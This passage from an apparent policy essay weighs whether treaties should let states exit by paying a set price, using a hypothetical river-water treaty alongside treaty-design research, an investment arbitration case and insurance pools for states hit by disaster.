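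Governments want flexibility in treaties. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations and found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent and escape clauses in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, no escape clause and no limit on their duration. These figures are weaker evidence for pricing exit, because a withdrawal clause may require only written notice and a waiting period. Some escape clauses also require approval, so someone must still judge the state's reasons.

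*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal. A long period protects a state that has invested in reliance on the treaty. If the downstream state has built canals for 100 units a month, its neighbour could demand concessions by threatening to leave. With ten years' notice, the downstream state could find other water or let the canals wear out before the exit took effect. According to Posner and Sykes, free withdrawal works well when neither side has made such investments or both have made similar ones, but treaties should restrict it when one side has much more to lose.

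### Judgment in setting the price

Opponents reply that pricing still requires a hard judgment, about losses instead of excuses. If the shortfall kills an orchard, the loss might be one harvest or twenty years of fruit. The dried-out wetland may have no market value. Posner and Sykes concede that WTO arbitrators use rules of thumb that generally do not measure what a government has lost. In one common method, the injured country may block as much trade as the violation did.

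Setting a price for exit can still require a judgment about fault, as a case from investment law shows. Hungary took over the airport investments of two Cypriot companies in Budapest. The treaty between Cyprus and Hungary set compensation for a lawful taking at the value on the date of the taking. In 2006 the *ADC* tribunal found the taking unlawful and used the value on the date of its award, which was higher. Posner and Sykes object that the price should be the same whether or not the taking was lawful. An AI enforcer that followed the tribunal's approach would have to decide whether an exit was justified before it could set the price.

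The best defence of pricing is that the parties can make most of these judgments before anyone knows which month will be short. They can agree on a schedule with a high price in the growing season and a low one in winter, and update it every five years. An AI could help by estimating the loss from crop and market data. Mistakes in the schedule would also do limited harm. If it sets the price at 45 when the loss is 50, the neighbour bears 5 of the loss, whereas a wrong ruling on an excuse can leave it with all 50.

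Brewster (2013) points out in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium* that a remedy covering the victim's loss permits efficient breaches, but one meant to deter every breach must take away the whole gain. In July, deterrence would require a charge of at least 80 million instead of 50 million. She also notes Posner and Sykes's point that a tribunal with limited remedies can create more opportunities for cheating than retaliation by the injured state would. Negotiators must therefore decide whether they want the water or would accept the money before they set a price.

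### Duties that should not be for sale

A rich upstream state might pay 50 million dollars a month to keep its golf courses green while poor farmers downstream lost their crops. The payment would cover the market value of the harvest, which is low partly because the farmers are poor. Money may not replace food or drinking water if neither is for sale nearby. The treaty could set a higher price, or allow paid exit only above the minimum flow that people downstream need to live. Setting a minimum flow is safer, because no price is certain to deter a rich enough government.

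According to Posner and Sykes, Pauwelyn's 2008 book goes further, arguing that a state should not normally be able to take another state's legal entitlement without consent, whatever it pays. A defender of pricing can answer that the downstream state consented when it signed a treaty containing the price. This answer is good for a recent treaty but weaker if the price is fifty years old and a later government has tried to change it.

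Weapons bans are a stronger case against pricing. A state that bought the right to build a banned biological weapon could cause losses far beyond what it could pay, many of them to people in countries outside the treaty. The other parties could not safely wait to find out how large the losses were. For such duties, a ban with verification and a difficult exit makes more sense than a charge, and the superintelligence draft assumes this.

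Even where a price is acceptable, it might weaken a government's sense of obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some Israeli day-care centres charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Lateness rose substantially and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently came to see extra care as a service they could buy. This is weak evidence about governments, but an upstream ministry might similarly stop trying to save water once its treasury started paying for shortfalls.

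### States that cannot pay

The strongest objection to pricing exit is the case of a state struck by disaster. If a landslide blocks the outlet, the upstream state cannot release the water at any price. The prospect of a charge may have encouraged it to look after the slope beforehand, but after the landslide the charge only moves the downstream farmers' loss to a government already paying for rescue and repairs. A poor state might have to borrow, or it might fail to pay, and then the farmers would have neither water nor money.

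Exempting disasters from the price would bring back the question of excuses, with more at stake. Governments choose the cheapest exit available. In trade, they often use anti-dumping duties instead of safeguards, because a country that accuses foreign exporters of unfair pricing owes no compensation. Rosendorff and Milner cite research describing such laws as "a poor man's" escape clause. If a blocked outlet cost nothing and a deliberate shortage cost 50 million, the upstream government could save 50 million by describing a deliberate shortage as a blockage.

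If an earthquake or landslide damages a dam and the upstream state can't deliver the water it owes, insurance would protect the farmers downstream better than an exemption. Both states could pay into a fund each year, and the fund would compensate the farmers when an earthquake or landslide at the dam measured above a set size. Caribbean governments have pooled some of their disaster risk in a similar way since 2007, through a facility that pays out based on measurements of storms and earthquakes. Like any arrangement with a measured trigger, it can fail to pay when there is real damage. The upstream state could also pay in instalments, or return extra water in later years. A government too poor to do any of these would still need its neighbour's forgiveness or a ruling that excused it.
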